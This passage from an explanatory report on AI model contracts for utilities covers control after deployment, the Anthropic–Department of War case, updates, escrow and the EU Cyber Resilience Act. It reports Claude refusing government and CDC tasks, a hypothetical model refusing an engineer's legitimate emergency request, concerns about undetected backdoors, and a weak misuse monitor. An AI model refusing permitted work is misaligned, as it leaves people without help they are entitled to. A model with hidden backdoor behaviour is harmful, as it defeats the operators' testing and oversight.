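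A vendor that acts quickly can ask for an urgent order against further use or disclosure. The court must weigh the public interest and the interests of third parties, so it may hesitate to stop the use of a model that a grid depends on. Under the directive, it can instead let the use continue if the alleged infringer provides a financial guarantee. Such an order may lapse once the weights are public, because they no longer meet the definition of a trade secret. Damages can compensate the vendor for its loss, but they don't remove the copies other people have already made.

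If a vendor built its model from stolen weights, an operator using the model can be liable once it knows, or should have known, about the theft. The directive lets a court order the operator to pay compensation instead of shutting the model down if the operator acted in good faith and a shutdown would cause it disproportionate harm. An operator can prepare by requiring the vendor to confirm where the model came from and to cover any such compensation.

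Enforcement across borders is slower. Dubey (2026) compares Germany, France and Italy and finds that the Trade Secrets Directive gives them a solid common foundation, but their national procedures differ. A party outside the EU may have no assets that a court can reach. Arbitration helps somewhat, because more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitral awards, but an arbitrator cannot bind a competitor that never signed the contract. An award against an insolvent company may also recover very little, so each side should check the other's finances and insurance before signing, and ask for a parent company guarantee if the other side is a subsidiary with few assets.

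## Who controls the model after it is installed

A contract sets out what the vendor and operator are allowed to do after delivery, but their practical control over the model depends largely on the form in which it is delivered.

| Power | Readable weights | Sealed weights | Vendor-run installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | The operator; the vendor can only offer a new version | The vendor prepares a new version and the operator installs it | The vendor prepares a new version and whoever runs the machines installs it |
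| Stop it | The operator | The operator at once; whoever controls the key, at the next renewal or restart | The operator, the company running the machines, and the vendor |
| See how people use it | The operator | The operator | The operator, and the company running the machines unless the design shuts its staff out |
| Keep it running after the relationship ends | The operator, if the licence allows it | The operator, until it needs a new key | Nobody, without the company running the machines |

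An operator that receives sealed weights cannot read or alter them, so it depends on the vendor for any change. The vendor, in turn, needs the operator to install new versions on machines the vendor cannot reach. In a vendor-run installation, the operator may not even control when the model changes. Cornelißen notes that new Claude models arrive in Amazon's AI Factories when they appear in AWS's ordinary regions, and that the suppliers decide which models each country gets.

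### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-documented dispute over these powers is between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department, which was the customer, has legal authority that no utility has, so a utility can learn more from the technical arguments than from the outcome.

According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic only supplied the model, to the department or to a prime contractor, and did not host the systems. Outside cloud companies and the department tested each new model before approving it, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests.

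Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The department's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael said these questions made him doubt that the software would keep working.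 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company did not object to that use.

In court filings in March and April, Anthropic replied that a deployed model is static. It said it had no back door or remote kill switch, could not see the department's prompts, and could change Claude only by training a new model, which the department could test first. The April filing made this argument specifically about classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. The government offered no evidence to rebut the argument. By August the department had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

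### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and she held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to switch suppliers (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

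In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, it upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers any person who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

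The majority also answered the argument about the kill switch by noting that every release gives Anthropic a fresh chance to shape Claude's behaviour through training. The judges reasoned that the department could not avoid this by keeping an old version, because it cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Besides the contract, the majority cited restrictions built into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The California ruling describes a case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. The majority feared something worse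 in wartime, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, sides with her. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief for the government, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto"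 over lawful operations.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Anthropic nevertheless argues that the two decisions conflict, and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

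### Behaviour that comes with the weights

Even if Anthropic is right that it cannot reach a deployed model, a customer may distrust what the company trained the model to do. Disconnecting a machine prevents remote interference but does not change the model's trained behavior, so a model that refuses a request on its first day will usually still refuse it a year later.

A model may refuse a utility's request even when the utility and its vendor are on good terms. Suppose a storm has damaged a substation and an engineer asks a language model how to bypass a safety interlock on a circuit breaker. The model may refuse because a saboteur might ask a similar question. Before installation, the operator should ask the vendor which subjects the model avoids and then test it with questions from past emergencies. Even if the model answers 300 such questions without refusing, its refusal rate on similar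 questions could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three). A load-forecasting model does not refuse requests, but it can have other hidden behaviour.

The department's memo was weak because it gave no evidence of a backdoor and did not explain why testing before deployment would be inadequate. The concern about backdoors was still reasonable, because tests can miss a well-hidden trigger in any vendor's model.

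The majority's remark about amber is more persuasive for some models than for others. A military that wants the latest capabilities has to keep accepting new versions, including whatever the vendor has trained into them. A utility can keep using a tested load forecaster for several years. Eventually electric cars and heat pumps will change the demand pattern, and the utility will need a new version or the ability to retrain the old one.

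### What the vendor cannot see or repair

The vendor of a model on an air-gapped network cannot see misuse. Anthropic's limits on military use were contractual, and it had no technical way to enforce them. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. A utility could run a similar monitor and have its own security staff review the results. The vendor would then depend on those staff, or on an independent auditor, to report serious misuse.

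Vendors also have difficulty dealing with faults from a distance. Suppose a vendor discovers that version 3.2 of its transformer model underestimates the temperature whenever a particular sensor fails. It has sold the model to ten air-gapped sites, but it cannot check which of them run version 3.2 or send a correction over the network. At first, it can only telephone them. The contract should therefore require each operator to keep a register of installed versions, provide a contact who is always on call, and confirm within a day that it has acted on a safety warning. In this case, the operator might only need to go back to the old temperature formula whenever that sensor fails.

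Sealing lets the vendor withdraw a flawed model by refusing to renew its key. A targeted warning is faster and safer, because the refusal takes effect only when the current key expires, perhaps weeks later, and also shuts down the model at sites where the flaw does no harm.

Some operators may agree to send out a little information through a data diode, a device that lets data leave a network but physically blocks incoming data. A weekly message with the version number and a count of large errors would help the vendor spot a fault common to several sites, without revealing any load readings.

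### Updates and rollback

The operator needs enough notice of new weights to repeat its tests, because new weights can change every answer, while a security patch for an ordinary program usually changes a few functions. In the notice, the vendor should explain why it is replacing the model, which answers are likely to change, whether the inputs have changed, and when support for the old version will end. The operator should be free to refuse an update that only adds features.

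Many urgent patches concern the runtime, and the vendor can often issue these without changing the weights. An operator should insist on receiving them separately from model updates. Otherwise, it may have to accept an untested model to close a security hole. On an isolated site, if staff carry in checked media every 14 days and testing takes another 10, a patch may take 24 days to reach live use. The vendor and operator therefore need to agree in advance on emergency delivery and a shorter test for critical patches.

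The operator should keep the previous version in case the new one performs poorly, and it must restore the whole package if it switches back. The original load forecaster scales a temperature forecast of 20 °C to about 1.1. If the new version's training temperatures averaged 13 °C instead of 11 °C, it scales the same temperature to about 0.9. An engineer who restores the old weights but not the old scaling will get wrong load forecasts and no error message. The operator must also restore the matching vocabulary files and any add-on trained for the old weights.

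Rolling back a sealed model also requires the vendor's approval, because the key service must still accept the old version. The vendor will want to revoke a vulnerable version quickly, but the operator will want to keep it until the new one has proved reliable. If the vulnerability is in the runtime, they can agree to keep the old weights approved for, say, 90 days, but only for use with the patched runtime.

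### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) makes some of these arrangements legal duties for manufacturers. It covers commercial hardware and software whose expected use includes connecting to a device or network. The Act normally still covers an air-gapped model, because the model connects to equipment inside the site.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
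| 10 December 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements for product security, support and updates apply |

Manufacturers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report on an exploited vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month of the notification. They must also inform affected users. These reporting duties cover products already on the market, whereas the main requirements apply to older products only after a substantial modification.

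From December 2027, the Act requires a manufacturer to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. Security updates are normally free, though a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must separate security updates from new features, which supports an operator's demand for runtime patches without new weights. The Act generally favours automatic updates, but its recitals make an exception for industrial sites where automatic updates could interfere with operations.

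The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, so it clearly covers a runtime and any product that combines one with a model. A file of weights alone is harder to classify. If an AI product is also high-risk under the AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements generally satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

An operator cannot rely on the Act to get every bad model repaired, because the Act's repair duty covers vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that somebody can exploit in a cyberattack. A planted backdoor would probably qualify. A model that underestimates a transformer's temperature by 6 °C on very hot days may be dangerous without being exploitable. The contract therefore has to set a deadline for correcting such errors, or at least for telling the operator how to avoid them.

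### When the vendor disappears or has to stop

The Department of War gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A utility may need at least as long, since it has to find a replacement and repeat its acceptance tests. The sealed model in the earlier example could stop working 45 days after its last key renewal. Depositing a transition key with a third party at the start is safer than relying on the vendor's promise to issue one when the relationship ends, because a bankrupt or sanctioned vendor may be unable to keep that promise.

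Insolvency law gives some customers limited help. In the United States, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee keep using intellectual property, including trade secrets, after the bankrupt company's trustee rejects the contract. The customer must keep paying and cannot make the trustee provide updates. Germany has no equivalent rule, and an insolvency administrator there can generally refuse to continue a contract that neither side has fully performed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer meet its duties must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but the warning does not give users a new key or a patch.

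An export ban could stop new versions, keys and technical advice at once, even if the vendor wanted to keep supplying them. In January 2025, the United States published a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, but in May, shortly before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would withdraw the rule. Under such a ban, readable weights already on the operator's machines would keep working, although the operator might face legal limits on using or transferring them.

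More often, a vendor will retire a model because it has a better one. The contract should therefore set a minimum support period and a notice period before withdrawal, and give the operator the right to keep using the last version afterwards.

### What escrow has to contain

In an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits material with a third party, who releases it to the operator if agreed events occur. Buyers of conventional software usually want the source code deposited, because a competent programmer can use it to maintain the product. The deposit for an AI model has to include more, and what it includes depends on what the operator wants to be able to do.

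| Purpose | What the vendor must deposit |
|---|---|
| Run the model | Weights, any decryption keys, configuration, input scaling, a working runtime and instructions |
| Adapt it | All of the above, plus source code for training and inference, build tools, training settings, a representative test set, and permission to modify the model |
| Rebuild it | All of the above, plus the training data or lawful access to it, the cleaning and labelling records, any base model, and the necessary licences |

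An operator that has the weights but not the source code may be unable to keep the model running. A compiled runtime can stop working when the operator replaces its servers, and nobody can easily rebuild it for the new machines without the source code. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) asks for the source code of some generator models for much the same reason.

Some repairs are also hard to make with only the weights. Suppose the vendor trained the load forecaster on data from 20 utilities, one of which had recorded all its summer readings an hour late. The proper repair is to correct those readings and train the model again. An operator with only the finished weights cannot remove the effect of the bad readings, because training has mixed it with the effects of the other data. The operator can continue training the model on its own readings, but the model may then lose useful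 knowledge from the other utilities, such as how demand behaves in a heatwave the operator has never had.

The vendor often cannot release the full training data, because much of it belongs to other customers. It can instead deposit the code, the data it has the right to share, and a test set covering rare conditions. Alternatively, a specialist company can retrain the model after a release event and give the operator only the result. Any deposit creates another copy that could be stolen, and the vendor may object to this. Storing the encrypted files with one company and the key with another reduces that risk.

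An untested deposit may be missing a password or a crucial library, so an independent engineer should build the system on a clean machine using only the deposited material. For the load forecaster, the engineer can cheaply retrain the whole model and compare its errors with the original's, though the weights need not match. Retraining a large language model would cost too much, so the engineer can check only that it runs and can be adapted slightly. The vendor has to update the deposit with every release, or the operator may recover a model it stopped using years ago.

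The release events should include the vendor ending support and the vendor failing to repair a serious fault by a deadline. Insolvency alone is a weaker trigger, because courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a clause that depends on it. An export ban could stop an agent in the vendor's country as well as the vendor, so the vendor should place the material in the operator's country while the export is still lawful.

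### Keeping an open-weight model in reserve

An operator can reduce this dependence by keeping an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, ready as a substitute. Nobody can switch off a copy the operator already holds, though the operator must still comply with the licence. Cornelißen points out that Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in the same week that it announced Claude for customers' own data centres.

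Keeping a substitute model in reserve costs money, though the download may be free. If the vendor owns the machines in the existing installation, the operator needs its own. A model with 140 gigabytes of weights fills most of two 80-gigabyte GPUs, and a spare set doubles that to four. Any add-on trained for the old model will not work with the substitute, so the operator has to keep its own training examples and adapt the substitute separately. It also has to run its safety tests on both models. If the developer released the weights free of charge and outside any commercial activity, there may be no manufacturer with support duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. The operator would then have to repair faults itself or pay another company to do so.

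The substitute model is useful only if staff can bring it into service quickly. The operator might give both models the same stored questions every three months and compare the answers. Once a year, it might run the control room's AI tools on the substitute for a day. These tests would also show how much quality the operator would lose by switching during a dispute.

For a narrow model, the fallback can be much simpler. A utility could forecast tomorrow's load from the same day last week and adjust it for temperature. If the vendor's model has a typical error of 2% and the simple method has one of 4%, the difference in a district with a load of 500 megawatts is 10 megawatts. The utility can compare the cost of holding that much extra generating capacity in reserve during the changeover with the price of escrow or a second AI model.
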